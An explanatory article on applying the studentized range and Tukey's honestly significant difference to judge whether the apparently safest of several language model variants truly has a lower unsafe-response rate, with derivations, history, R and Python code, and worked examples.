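# Testing whether the safest of many AI model variants is really safer, using the studentized range

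## Why does choosing the safest of many model variants call for a special test?

The studentized range is a statistic for comparing several averages. It is the highest average minus the lowest, divided by a measure of how much such averages vary by chance. Statisticians were applying it to potato trials by the 1940s, and people still use it to test whether the spread among many alternatives is more than noise. Developers of language models often face this question, sometimes when measuring safety.

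Training a language model produces many variants: checkpoints (snapshots from partway through training), fine-tunes (models after extra training on chosen examples), and runs of the same recipe from different random starting points. A developer can test them all on one benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts, and publish the variant with the best score. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite an example from general performance testing. Before one release, Meta tried 27 variants of Llama 4 on a platform that compares models with each other, and released the best. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOTA or Luck?* that benchmark scores are noisy, so picking the top one rewards sampling luck along with real ability.

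Suppose a developer has ten variants and a benchmark of 500 prompts that a model should refuse. The developer runs each variant on all 500 prompts and counts the answers that a judge, usually another language model, marks as unsafe. The share of unsafe answers is the variant's unsafe-response rate. The lowest of the ten rates is 8.0% (40 unsafe answers), the highest is 12.4% (62), and the average is 10%. The developer announces that the variant with the 8.0% rate is the safest.

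The winner is the variant with the lowest observed harm rate. The best variant is the one with the lowest true rate, which is the rate it would show over an endless supply of similar prompts. The true rates are unknown, so the winner may not be the best variant. Even a true rate covers only the kind of prompts in that benchmark, so it is not a complete measure of safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds that a harm rate also depends on the scoring rule and how testers elicit answers, so it can change while the model stays the same. For example, *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compares rankings of six models under 12 wordings of the judge's instructions. The safest and least safe models almost always kept their places, but models in the middle swapped.

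### How far a score moves by chance

Another 500 prompts of the same kind would have given the ten variants somewhat different rates. The standard error measures this variation as the standard deviation of an average score across many repeats of the evaluation. For a true rate p and n independent prompts, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n). With a rate of 10% and 500 prompts, that is 0.0134, or 1.34 percentage points. About two thirds of repeat evaluations would land within 1.34 points of the true rate, and about 95% within 2.6 points.

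Besides the choice of prompts, another source of noise is the randomness with which a model usually generates its answers. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a prompt that gets a safe answer on one run may get a harmful one on the next. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) measured the effect on whole scores by running a test of 100 adversarial prompts five times on each of six models, with a new random seed each time. The standard deviation of a single model's safety rate across the five runs was up to 4.8 points. With that much noise, two runs of the same model could easily differ by four points.

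To judge whether two variants differ, a statistician starts from a null hypothesis, here that their true rates are equal. The p-value is the probability, if that hypothesis is true, that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is called a Type I error, and someone who follows the convention will make this error in 5% of tests where the null hypothesis is true.

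The developer can apply the ordinary two-sample test to the rates of 8.0% and 12.4%. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √2 times that of either score alone, which here gives 1.90 points. The observed gap of 4.4 points is 2.3 times that standard error, so the p-value is about 0.02 and the difference appears statistically significant.

### What picking the extremes does to the test

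A p-value of 0.02 would be correct if the developer had chosen the two variants before seeing any scores, but the developer looked at ten scores and picked the two farthest apart. Even if all ten models were identical, chance would produce a sizable gap between the highest and lowest scores.

Its average size follows from a short argument. Take k equal variants with independent, normally distributed scores, and measure everything in standard errors of one score. Let Φ(x) be the chance that a single score falls below the point x. Then x lies somewhere between the lowest and the highest score unless all k scores fall below it, which has probability Φ(x)^k, or all k fall above it, which has probability (1 − Φ(x))^k. Adding up, over every x, the probability that x lies inside the gap gives the gap's expected length:

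d₂(k) = ∫ [1 − Φ(x)^k − (1 − Φ(x))^k] dx

SAS's *D2 Function*, a page of software documentation, cites Tippett (1925) for this formula. Factory engineers use the same number to monitor production lines, so the University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts* lists it for every k up to 25. The average gaps in the table below come from that list. The fourth column converts them into points for a 500-prompt benchmark and a true rate of 10%. The last column gives the chance that an ordinary two-sample test at the 5% level will find a difference between the two extreme variants when all k are truly equal.

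| Equal variants (k) | Pairs | Average gap, highest to lowest (standard errors) | The same gap in percentage points | Chance of a false "significant" for the extreme pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.13 | 1.5 | 5% |
| 5 | 10 | 2.33 | 3.1 | 29% |
| 10 | 45 | 3.08 | 4.1 | 63% |
| 20 | 190 | 3.73 | 5.0 | 92% |

An ordinary test at the 5% level treats two scores as different if they are at least 1.96 × √2, or 2.77, standard errors apart. But the highest and lowest scores among ten equally safe variants are 3.08 standard errors apart on average. Applied to those two scores, the test will give a false positive more often than not, and with twenty variants it will almost always do so. The developer's gap of 4.4 points is 3.28 standard errors, and ten equally safe variants produce a gap at least that wide about 38% of the time. The studentized range test compares the observed gap with the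 distribution of gaps that k equally safe variants would produce, so it gives a probability of this kind instead of the ordinary test's 0.02.

The chance gap grows quickly at first and then slowly, so it is already a serious problem for a developer with only five checkpoints. *Expressions for the First Two Moments of the Range* (2025) plots d₂ for up to 1,000 values and shows that it rises roughly with the logarithm of their number. Going from two variants to ten adds almost two standard errors to the expected gap, and going from ten to twenty adds about two thirds of one.

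Counting tests shows the same problem. Four variants form six pairs. If a researcher runs six independent tests of true null hypotheses at the 5% level, the chance of no false positives is 0.95^6, or about 74%, so the chance of at least one is about 26%. The chance of at least one false positive in a set of comparisons is called the family-wise error rate. The six comparisons between variants are not independent, because each variant takes part in three of them, and the true rate for four equal variants is nearer 20%. For ten variants and 45 pairs, SAS's *The GLM Procedure* derives 90% by the independence formula and describes it as a pessimistic approximation. The table gives 63% for ten variants, assuming normal scores with a known standard error.

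A developer who tests only the two variants that are farthest apart will get a false positive exactly as often as one who tests all 45 pairs and reports any success. If any pair would pass the 2.77 threshold, the farthest pair passes it too, since no other pair has a larger difference. According to course notes from Carnegie Mellon University, people always look for the biggest difference, and to find it they must be willing to look at every pair.

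One popular remedy is to first run an analysis of variance, a single test of whether all the averages are equal, and to run ordinary pairwise tests only if the result is significant. This works when all the variants are equal, because the first test stops most false alarms. It fails in a situation that should be familiar to model developers, where one checkpoint of ten is so badly broken that nobody would release it and the other nine are equally safe. The overall test will almost certainly be significant because of the broken checkpoint, and the nine equal variants will then be compared with each other in 36 tests that aren't corrected for their number. SAS gives 84% as the upper limit on the chance of a false positive among those tests, so the developer could easily conclude that one of the nine is safer than the others when it isn't.

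### Three claims behind the word "safest"

Correcting for selection settles how large a gap has to be. It leaves open what the developer may say once the gap is large enough, and "our safest variant" can carry any of three claims:

1. The variants are not all equal.
2. The winner has a lower true rate than one particular variant, such as the model now in use.
3. The winner has a lower true rate than every other variant.

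A variant that is safer than every other variant is also safer than the model now in use, if that model is among those tested. If it is safer than even one variant, then the variants are not all equally safe. The reverse implications do not hold. If one checkpoint is broken and the other nine are equally safe, the variants differ and each of the nine is safer than the broken one, but no variant is safer than all the others. Most readers will take "safest" to mean safer than every other variant, which is the hardest of the three claims to establish.

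Agricultural statisticians faced the same difficulty. John Tukey, after whom the best-known studentized range test is named, complained that a researcher who learns only that the averages "are not all alike" is left "thoroughly unsatisfied". Tukey (1949), in *Comparing Individual Means in the Analysis of Variance*, works through a trial of seven potato varieties whose average yields ran from 341.9 to 387.1, with a standard error of about 9.5. The gap between the highest and lowest averages is 4.7 standard errors, compared with the 2.7 expected on average if all seven varieties were equal. Tukey's procedure separated the lowest variety from the rest but found no overall evidence of differences among the other six, the top two of which averaged 387.1 and 386.3. A grower could therefore conclude that one variety was poor, but not which was best.

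Model leaderboards have the same problem. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, Xu and colleagues placed 13 of 173 models in a leading tier but could not determine their order from the data. Yang and Chen checked 394 claims that a model on another leaderboard was better than the one ranked next to it, and 391 of them lacked statistical support even before any correction for selection. Both leaderboards measure capability rather than safety, but the statistics of comparing close scores are the same for both.

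The ordinary two-sample test is sound for comparing two variants if the developer chose both before scoring anything. If the developer instead compares last year's model with the best of nine new candidates, one side of the comparison was still selected for its score. Yang and Chen study this arrangement and find that the usual error bars are too short, by an amount that depends on the number of candidates and how strongly their scores are correlated.

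Statistical procedures differ in which of these claims they can support. SAS reproduces a classification of methods by the statistician Jason Hsu. Some methods show only that "means are different", stronger ones show which means are different, and still stronger ones also put limits on the size of each difference. Testing whether the winner beats everything else is a separate problem with its own literature. *Is the Selected Population the Best?* (Gutmann and Maymin, 1987) bases its test on the gap between the two leading scores, which in the developer's case belong to the winner and the runner-up, the variant with the second-lowest observed rate. The test does not use the distance from the winner to the worst variant, which is the only distance the studentized range uses.

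## What is the studentized range, and where does its null distribution come from?

Suppose that each of k variants has n scores, and let s² be the pooled variance, the average of the k variances within the variants. The studentized range is then

q = (largest mean − smallest mean) / (s/√n)

The average of n independent scores has a standard deviation √n times smaller than that of a single score, so s/√n is the pooled standard error of a mean. The estimate s uses only the scatter of scores around their own variant's mean. Real differences between variants therefore don't affect it, whereas they would inflate an estimate based on the spread of the k means.

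The reliability of s depends on its degrees of freedom, ν, the number of independent deviations used to calculate it. The deviations of n scores from their mean add up to zero, so the last one follows from the other n − 1. For k variants with n scores each, ν = k(n − 1). "Studentizing" a statistic means dividing it by an estimated standard deviation because the true one, σ, is unknown. The word comes from "Student", the pen name of the statistician William Gosset.

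For example, Keuls (1952), in *The Use of the "Studentized Range" in Connection with an Analysis*, compared 13 varieties of white cabbage, each grown on three plots. The heaviest variety averaged 1,760 grams a head and the lightest 977, a difference of 783 grams. The standard deviation of a single plot was 111.5 grams, so the standard error of a three-plot average was 111.5/√3, or 64.4 grams, and q was 783/64.4, or 12.2. The formula k(n − 1) would give 26 degrees of freedom, but Keuls also adjusted for differences between three blocks of the field, which reduced them to 24. To judge whether 12.2 is large, a breeder needs to know how large q becomes when all 13 varieties are alike.

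### The range of k equal means when σ is known

If the variants are truly equal, their means vary around one true value. Subtracting that value from every mean leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Dividing by σ/√n then turns the means into k draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The distribution of the range of those draws, R, depends only on k, so the same calculation works for crop trials and language models.

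If the lowest draw belongs to variant A and falls at the point z, then R is at most some distance r when the other k − 1 draws all lie between z and z + r. A single draw does so with probability Φ(z + r) − Φ(z), where Φ(x) is again the chance that a draw falls below x. Because the draws are independent, the probability that all k − 1 do so is [Φ(z + r) − Φ(z)]^(k − 1).

The height of the bell curve, φ(z), measures how likely A is to fall near z in the first place, and an integral adds up the cases over every z. Any of the k variants could be the lowest, but only one of them can be, so the total is k times the result for A:

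P(R ≤ r) = k ∫ φ(z) [Φ(z + r) − Φ(z)]^(k−1) dz

The integral runs over all z from −∞ to ∞. The same formula appears in SciPy's *Studentized Range Distribution*, a documentation page for a Python library, together with its derivative, the density of R:

k(k − 1) ∫ φ(z) φ(z + r) [Φ(z + r) − Φ(z)]^(k−2) dz

In the density, the lowest draw is at z, the highest is at z + r, and the remaining k − 2 lie between them. There are k choices for the lowest draw and then k − 1 for the highest.

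The first integral is simple enough to evaluate with a pocket calculator. The table below shows the calculation for k = 10 and r = 3.28, the gap in the example of ten variants with rates from 8.0% to 12.4%. Each row corresponds to one possible position of the lowest draw, in steps of 0.5.

| z | φ(z) | Chance that one other draw lies within 3.28 above z | Chance that all nine do | φ(z) × chance for all nine |
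|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 0.0044 | 0.609 | 0.012 | 0.0001 |
| −2.5 | 0.0175 | 0.776 | 0.102 | 0.0018 |
| −2.0 | 0.0540 | 0.877 | 0.307 | 0.0166 |
| −1.5 | 0.1295 | 0.896 | 0.371 | 0.0480 |
| −1.0 | 0.2420 | 0.830 | 0.187 | 0.0453 |
| −0.5 | 0.3521 | 0.689 | 0.035 | 0.0123 |
| 0.0 | 0.3989 | 0.499 | 0.002 | 0.0008 |

The last column adds up to 0.125. Multiplying by the step of 0.5 and by k = 10 gives 0.62, so the chance of a wider gap is 38%, as mentioned earlier. Most of the total comes from lowest draws between −2 and −0.5. A much lower draw is rare, and the other nine are unlikely to all fall close enough to it. A much higher draw is unlikely to have all nine others above it.

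### Replacing σ with an estimate

With real data σ is unknown, and s may be too high or too low. Let u = s/σ, so that u = 1 is a perfect estimate. If the scores are normal, νu² follows the chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of ν squared standard normal draws. The ratio u then follows a scaled chi distribution, with density

g(u) = [ν^(ν/2) / (Γ(ν/2) · 2^(ν/2 − 1))] · u^(ν−1) · e^(−νu²/2)

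Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The part in square brackets only makes the total probability equal one. The rest describes a hump near u = 1 that narrows as ν grows. The standard deviation of u is roughly 1/√(2ν), which is 0.22 for ν = 10 and 0.01 for ν = 5,000.

For a given u, the studentized range is q = R/u, so q is at most x exactly when R is at most xu. Since u is independent of R, the overall probability is the average of P(R ≤ xu) over all values of u, weighted by their density:

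P(q ≤ x) = ∫ g(u) · P(R ≤ xu) du, with u running from 0 to ∞

This is the null distribution of the studentized range. Writing out P(R ≤ xu) turns it into a double integral, the form given in NAG's *G01EMF*, the manual page for a routine in a commercial numerical library. The distribution depends only on k and ν, not on the true mean or σ.

Averaging over u stretches the upper tail. If the estimate s is 30% too low, q is 43% too high, but if s is 30% too high, q is only 23% too low. Large values of q are therefore more common than large values of R, especially when ν is small.

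With two variants, the studentized range gives the same test as the ordinary two-sample t-test. The t statistic divides the difference between two means by its own standard error, s√(2/n), while q divides it by the standard error of one mean, s/√n, so q = √2·|t|. The integral for known σ agrees. For k = 2 it reduces to 2Φ(r/√2) − 1, which is the probability that the difference between two standard normal draws, a normal variable with standard deviation √2, falls within r of zero. The 5% threshold for q is therefore √2 times the threshold for |t|, which gives √2 × 1.96 = 2.77 when ν is large and √2 × 2.228 = 3.15 when ν = 10.

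### Critical values and why they rise slowly

The 5% critical value is the number that q exceeds with probability 5% when all the variants are equal. In the table below, the values for up to ten variants match a University of Washington table, and the row for 20 comes from the same distribution. The last column gives the p-value that an ordinary two-sample test would assign to a pair of variants whose difference is exactly at the large-ν critical value.

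| Variants (k) | Critical q, ν = 10 | Critical q, large ν | Ordinary p-value at the large-ν threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.15 | 2.77 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3.88 | 3.31 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 4.33 | 3.63 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 4.65 | 3.86 | 0.0064 |
| 10 | 5.60 | 4.47 | 0.0016 |
| 20 | 6.47 | 5.01 | 0.0004 |

Going from two variants to twenty raises the number of pairs from 1 to 190, but the large-ν threshold less than doubles because the tails of the normal curve fall off so quickly. For a single pair of equal variants, the chance of a gap wider than r standard errors shrinks roughly as e^(−r²/4), while the number of pairs grows only as about k²/2. To offset the extra pairs, r has to grow about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of k. For example, doubling the variants from 10 to 20 makes 4.2 times as many pairs, and raising the threshold from 4.47 to 5.01 makes a false alarm from any one pair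 a quarter as likely.

The Bonferroni correction, a simpler remedy, divides 0.05 by the number of pairs. For ten variants, it requires an ordinary p-value of 0.05/45, or 0.0011, compared with 0.0016 for the studentized range. It is stricter than necessary because it does not account for the overlap among the comparisons. Two pairs that share an unusually low variant tend to give false alarms together, and the range formula accounts for this exactly.

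A small ν raises every threshold, especially when there are many variants. Comparing two variants with ν = 10 but using the large-ν threshold of 2.77 would give a false positive about 8% of the time. With hundreds of scores per variant, the effect of ν is negligible.

For 13 varieties and 24 degrees of freedom, Keuls used a critical value of 5.22, which corresponds to a gap of 336 grams. The t-test's threshold was only 188 grams, less than the average range of 215 grams for 13 identical varieties. The observed gap of 783 grams exceeded both thresholds.

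### What the result assumes

The derivation gives the exact null distribution under five conditions, besides the null hypothesis that all the true means are equal:

1. **The k means are independent of each other.** Otherwise the chance that all the other draws lie within r of the lowest is not a product of k − 1 equal factors.
2. **The means are normally distributed.** The functions φ and Φ both describe the normal curve.
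3. **Scores have the same variance σ² within every variant.** A single s can then stand for the noise in all of them.
4. **Every variant has the same number of scores, n.** With equal variances, this gives all the means the same standard error.
5. **The estimate s is independent of the means, and νs²/σ² has a chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom.** The last step of the derivation relies on both facts.

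All five conditions hold if the individual scores are independent and normal, with equal variance and equal n. The normal distribution is the only one for which a sample's average and variance are independent. The second and fifth conditions matter less on a big benchmark, because averages of many non-normal scores are close to normal by the central limit theorem, and s barely varies when ν is large. A large n does not fix unequal variances or dependence between variants, and both can arise when variants are scored yes-or-no on shared prompts.

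When variants have different numbers of scores, the Tukey–Kramer method replaces 1/n in the squared standard error with the average of 1/n₁ and 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of scores for the two variants being compared. The critical value stays the same. According to *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Multiple Comparisons* (Benjamini and Braun, 2002), Tukey conjectured in 1953 that the method gives no more false positives than intended. An influential 1966 textbook advised against the method because it lacked a proof, but practitioners increasingly used it anyway, and Anthony Hayter proved the conjecture in 1984.

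### From Student's paper to reliable tables

Gosset introduced the statistic in 1927, in a paper on errors in routine laboratory analysis. Using it as a test required critical values, which were hard to calculate by hand because of the double integral. Newman (1939), in *The distribution of range in samples from a normal population*, calculated the 5% and 1% critical values exactly for ranges of two and three values, approximated them for ranges of more, and applied them to three analyses of variance. Pearson and Hartley (1943), in *Tables of the probability integral of the studentized range*, covered ranges of up to 20 values. They started from the probability for known σ and added correction terms in 1/ν and 1/ν² to allow for the uncertainty in s.

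Tukey's name became attached to the test only after his 1949 paper. In that paper, Tukey discussed Newman's use of the studentized range but proposed a different procedure, in which he tested in turn for a wide gap between neighbouring means, a single straggler, and excess variation in what remained. This procedure separated the lowest potato variety from the rest. Newman's range analysis of the same data was less decisive, because the remaining varieties looked alike if one removed either the lowest variety or the top two.

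In a 1953 monograph, *The Problem of Multiple Comparisons*, Tukey applied the studentized range to simultaneous comparisons of all pairs of means. The monograph introduced the honestly significant difference, the smallest gap between two means that is significant under Tukey's test. According to Benjamini and Braun, Tukey released the monograph only as a mimeograph, available on request, and included approximations for more than 20 means, which the existing tables did not cover.

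Keuls developed a range test after a 1948 lecture on a related problem, without at first knowing this literature. The Dutch plant-breeding institute where Keuls worked used the test regularly from early 1950. After testing the full range, Keuls removed the highest or lowest variety and tested the rest against a smaller critical value, repeating this step with fewer varieties each time. This became the Newman–Keuls procedure. Keuls acknowledged that false conclusions could accumulate over the later steps, and wrote that "Mathematical study about a good test remains to be done."

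In *Critical Values for Duncan's New Multiple Range Test* (1960), Harter traced sizable errors in published critical values to the Pearson–Hartley tables, whose correction terms were inaccurate for ν up to about 20. Harter's group at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base recalculated the probabilities on a Univac Scientific computer. Harter's *Tables of Range and Studentized Range* (1960) extended the critical values to 100 means and gave them to four significant figures.

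Copying can still introduce errors into a correct table. For eight means and ν = 2, the University of Washington table prints 43.03 instead of 13.03, between neighbouring entries of 12.44 and 13.54. Recomputing any critical value that matters takes one line of code.

### Software and a simulation

In R, `qtukey` returns critical values and `ptukey` returns probabilities. The call `qtukey(0.95, nmeans = 10, df = 10)` gives 5.60, and `ptukey(3.28, nmeans = 10, df = Inf, lower.tail = FALSE)` gives the 38% found above. The number of variants goes into `nmeans`, not `nranges`. R Documentation's *The Studentized Range Distribution* describes `nranges` as a "number of groups", but it should stay at 1. According to the same page, `qtukey` is accurate to four decimal places.

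In Python, the function is `scipy.stats.studentized_range`. Its `ppf` method gives critical values, and `studentized_range.ppf(0.95, 10, 10)` also returns 5.60. Its `sf` method gives p-values. SciPy treats σ as known and drops the outer integral when ν exceeds 100,000, while NAG does so when ν exceeds 2,000.

*An Accurate Implementation of the Studentized Range Distribution for Python* (Wallan, Chmiel and Haberland) describes how the SciPy code was written. A direct translation of the double integral took about 12 seconds to compute one probability, and the final version took about 6 milliseconds. The code also had to use logarithms, because ν^(ν/2) is too large for ordinary computer arithmetic at ν = 400. The paper's test case is q = 3.773 with k = 3 and ν = 12, which should give a probability of 0.95. The text accidentally swaps the labels k and ν, although the code has them in the right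 order. Anyone who makes the same mistake when calling these functions will get the critical value for 12 means and ν = 3, which is more than twice as large.

A simulation reproduces the distribution without any integrals:

1. Draw k standard normal numbers and subtract the smallest from the largest to get R.
2. Draw one chi-squared number with ν degrees of freedom, divide it by ν and take the square root to get u.
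3. Record q = R/u.
4. Repeat many times and find the value that 5% of the results exceed.

In Python this takes a few lines:

```python
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
k, nu, runs = 10, 10, 200_000
R = np.ptp(rng.standard_normal((runs, k)), axis=1)
u = np.sqrt(rng.chisquare(nu, runs) / nu)
print(np.quantile(R / u, 0.95))
```

The result should be within about 0.02 of 5.60. Replacing the last line with `np.mean(R / u >= q)` estimates the p-value of an observed q as the share of simulated values at or above it.

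A slower version simulates individual scores. Ten variants with two normal scores each also have ν = 10, so calculating their means, pooled variance and q in every run should give the same critical value, 5.60. This version doesn't have to assume the chi distribution or the independence of s, because both follow from the simulated scores. Replacing the normal scores with ones that resemble a real benchmark's shows how far the true critical value moves when an assumption fails.

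## How is the test carried out on a set of model variants?

Suppose a developer scores eight variants of a model, labelled A to H, each on its own set of 500 prompts. The numbers below are invented.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 60 | 70 | 72 | 75 | 78 | 81 | 85 | 99 |
| Unsafe-response rate (%) | 12.0 | 14.0 | 14.4 | 15.0 | 15.6 | 16.2 | 17.0 | 19.8 |

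Giving each variant its own set of prompts keeps the eight rates independent, which the test assumes. Developers more often give every variant the same prompts, which requires a different standard error.

1. **Find the variance within each variant.** If an unsafe answer scores 1 and a safe answer scores 0, the unsafe-response rate p is the mean score. The variance of the 500 scores is p(1 − p) × 500/499, which runs from 0.106 for A to 0.159 for H.
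2. **Pool the variances.** Their average is s² = 0.1308, so s = 0.3616. The pooled standard error of a rate is 0.3616/√500 = 0.0162, or 1.62 percentage points, with ν = 8 × 499 = 3,992 degrees of freedom.
3. **Calculate q.** The gap between H and A is 7.8 points, so q = 7.8/1.617 = 4.82.
4. **Compare q with the critical value.** For eight means and this many degrees of freedom, the 5% critical value is 4.29. Since 4.82 is larger, the developer rejects the hypothesis that all eight variants have the same true rate.

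The p-value is 0.015: eight equally safe variants would produce a gap this wide in about 1.5% of evaluations. In Python, the whole calculation is:

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import studentized_range
unsafe = np.array([60, 70, 72, 75, 78, 81, 85, 99])
n, k = 500, len(unsafe)
p = unsafe / n
se = np.sqrt(np.mean(p * (1 - p)) / (n - 1))
nu = k * (n - 1)
q = (p.max() - p.min()) / se
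hsd = studentized_range.ppf(0.95, k, nu) * se
print(q, studentized_range.sf(q, k, nu), hsd)
```

### Which pairs differ

The honestly significant difference (HSD) is the critical q times the pooled standard error, here 4.29 × 1.617, or 6.9 points. Only A and H are that far apart. The next widest gap, between B and H, is 5.8 points.

An ordinary two-sample test requires a gap of only 4.5 points (1.96 × √2 × 1.617) for significance, so it would flag five of the 28 pairs. The table gives the p-values for those five pairs before and after three kinds of correction.

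| Pair | Gap (points) | Ordinary p | Tukey p | Bonferroni p | Holm p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and H | 7.8 | 0.00065 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| B and H | 5.8 | 0.011 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| C and H | 5.4 | 0.018 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| A and G | 5.0 | 0.029 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| D and H | 4.8 | 0.036 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The developer can say that A is safer than H on prompts of this kind, but not that A is safer than B, the runner-up, let alone all the others.

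A and H differ significantly from each other, but D does not differ significantly from either. These results are consistent because a non-significant result is not evidence that two means are equal. D's true rate could match A's, match H's or lie in between. OnlineStatBook's *All Pairwise Comparisons Among Means* discusses the same pattern in a psychology experiment on whether a smile earns a person more lenient treatment. A false smile earned significantly more leniency than a neutral face, but a miserable smile did not differ significantly from either.

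### Why one threshold covers every pair

The null distribution of q assumes that all the variants are equally safe. But the developer also wants protection against false claims when only some variants differ, as when one checkpoint is broken.

Let μᵢ be variant i's true rate, x̄ᵢ its observed rate, and eᵢ = x̄ᵢ − μᵢ the error. For any two variants, the error in the observed gap is the difference between their two errors, and no difference between two errors can exceed the range of all of them:

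|(x̄ᵢ − x̄ⱼ) − (μᵢ − μⱼ)| = |eᵢ − eⱼ| ≤ largest error − smallest error

The error in each variant's measured rate has a mean of zero, whatever the true rate is, so the range of the errors divided by the pooled standard error follows the studentized range distribution even when the variants differ. Course notes from the University of Texas at Austin define the statistic this way, subtracting each group's true mean before taking the range.

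With 95% probability, the range of the errors is below the HSD, so all 28 observed gaps are within 6.9 points of the true gaps. The developer would falsely claim a difference between two equally safe variants only if error alone produced an observed gap of 6.9 points or more. That can happen only in the remaining 5% of evaluations, so the family-wise error rate is at most 5%.

The critical value for ten variants is 4.47. If one checkpoint is broken and the other nine are equally safe, the range of those nine will exceed 4.47 standard errors only about 4% of the time.

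### Simultaneous intervals

The same argument gives a confidence interval for every true gap, and all the intervals are correct together with 95% probability:

(x̄ᵢ − x̄ⱼ) ± q* × s/√n

Here q* is the critical value, and each interval extends 6.9 points on either side of the observed gap. H's true rate is between 0.9 and 14.7 points higher than A's. The interval for H minus B runs from −1.1 to 12.7 points, which includes zero, so the two are not significantly different. The interval for B minus A runs from −4.9 to 8.9 points, so B, the runner-up, could be almost 5 points safer than A, the winner, or almost 9 points less safe.

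According to Benjamini and Braun, Tukey preferred confidence intervals to significance tests wherever they were feasible. SAS says that intervals make non-statisticians less likely to conclude that two means are equal because their difference is not significant. The lower end of the interval also matters for a safety claim. Although the observed gap is 7.8 points, the data are compatible with a true difference of less than one point.

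The intervals shrink with the square root of the number of prompts. The developer would need about 6,000 prompts per variant, instead of 500, to reduce the HSD to the observed 2-point gap between A and B.

### Unequal numbers of prompts

Timeouts or a limited budget may leave some variants with fewer scores. By the Tukey–Kramer method, variants i and j, with nᵢ and nⱼ scores, then differ significantly if

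|x̄ᵢ − x̄ⱼ| > q* × s × √[½(1/nᵢ + 1/nⱼ)]

The pooled variance s² now gives more weight to variants with more scores, and ν is the total number of scores minus k.

Suppose A had answered only 300 prompts, 36 of them unsafely, so that its rate was still 12.0%. The pooled s would be 0.3635. For A and H, the expression under the root would be ½(1/300 + 1/500) = 1/375, and the threshold would be 4.29 × 0.3635/√375, or about 8.0 points, so the gap of 7.8 points would no longer be significant. For two variants with 500 prompts each, the threshold would barely change, at 7.0 points. The 375 is the harmonic mean of 300 and 500, which is closer to the smaller number, so adding prompts for one variant cannot fully make up for having fewer for the other.

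### Bonferroni and Holm

In the eight-variant example, the Bonferroni correction tests each of the 28 pairs at a level of 0.05/28, or 0.0018, which requires a gap of 7.1 points instead of 6.9. It is still a common choice. In *Comparing multiple comparisons*, Midway, Robertson and colleagues (2020) searched ecology journals and found 20,801 reported uses of Bonferroni, compared with 7,800 of Tukey's HSD.

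Holm's method improves on Bonferroni by working through the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/28, the next with 0.05/27, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that fails. The threshold rises because once a pair has passed, there are fewer true null hypotheses left to guard against. In the example, the pair A and H passes with a p-value of 0.00065. The pair B and H fails because its p-value of 0.011 is larger than 0.05/27, or 0.0019.

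All three corrections give the same answer here, but a small difference in threshold can matter with real data. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six language models on 1,497 questions from a test of knowledge and reasoning. In the main analysis, Tukey's method found significant differences in three of the 15 pairs, and Bonferroni in only two. The third pair had an ordinary p-value of 0.0034, just over Bonferroni's limit of 0.0033, while its Tukey p-value was 0.040. *A Practical Guide to Choosing Multiple-Comparison Tests for Efficacy Analysis* (2026) reports that, in data on tumour volumes, Tukey's HSD had the highest power of the all-pairs tests that controlled false positives, except when the differences were very large.

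However, Bonferroni and Holm are more flexible because they work with p-values from any valid test, including tests that account for shared prompts. They can also be more powerful than Tukey's method when the developer plans only a few comparisons. If H is the current model and the developer decides in advance to compare only the seven candidates with it, Bonferroni divides 0.05 by 7, and the required gap falls to 6.2 points. Holm can do better when many pairs clearly differ, because its later thresholds are more lenient.

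### Why the F test can disagree

The usual analysis of variance is based on the F statistic, which compares the variance of the k means with the variance that chance alone would give them:

F = n × (variance of the means) / s²

In the example, the variance of the eight rates is 5.31 squared points and the squared standard error is 2.62, so F = 2.03, just above the critical value of 2.01. The F test's p-value is 0.048, compared with 0.015 for the studentized range. If A had given 61 unsafe answers instead of 60, F would fall to 1.95 and no longer be significant. The studentized range would be 4.70, still above its critical value of 4.29.

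The range depends only on the two most extreme variants, while F depends on how far every variant is from the average. When A and H are far from the average and the other six are close together, most of the variants add little to F. When the variants form two clusters, they all add to F, which can then be significant even if the range is not. If four variants had a rate of 13.0% and four had 18.0%, F would be 2.73 (p = 0.008), but q would be only 3.09 (p = 0.36) and no pair would be significantly different.

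In that case the evidence is the difference between two averages of four variants each, which are more precise than the rates of single variants. Scheffé's method tests comparisons of this kind as well as pairs, and is the counterpart of the F test. According to SAS, it never finds a significant comparison when F is non-significant. Because it covers so many more comparisons, it is less sensitive to any one pair. In the eight-variant example, two variants would have to differ by 8.6 points to be significantly different, and even A and H do not.

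Gurvich and Naumova (2021), in *Logical contradictions in the One-way ANOVA and Tukey-Kramer multiple comparisons tests*, drew random samples from the same three normal distributions and found that the F test and Tukey's method can disagree in either direction. In the first sample, two of the three means were close together, and F was significant (p = 0.048) while the smallest Tukey p-value was 0.060. In the second, the means were more evenly spread, and F was not significant (p = 0.056) while Tukey's method found a significant difference between the largest and smallest means (p = 0.0496). Both tests are valid at the 5% level, but they are sensitive to different patterns of means. Gurvich and Naumova call the second outcome a contradiction because two means cannot differ if all three are equal, but a non-significant F does not establish that all three are equal.

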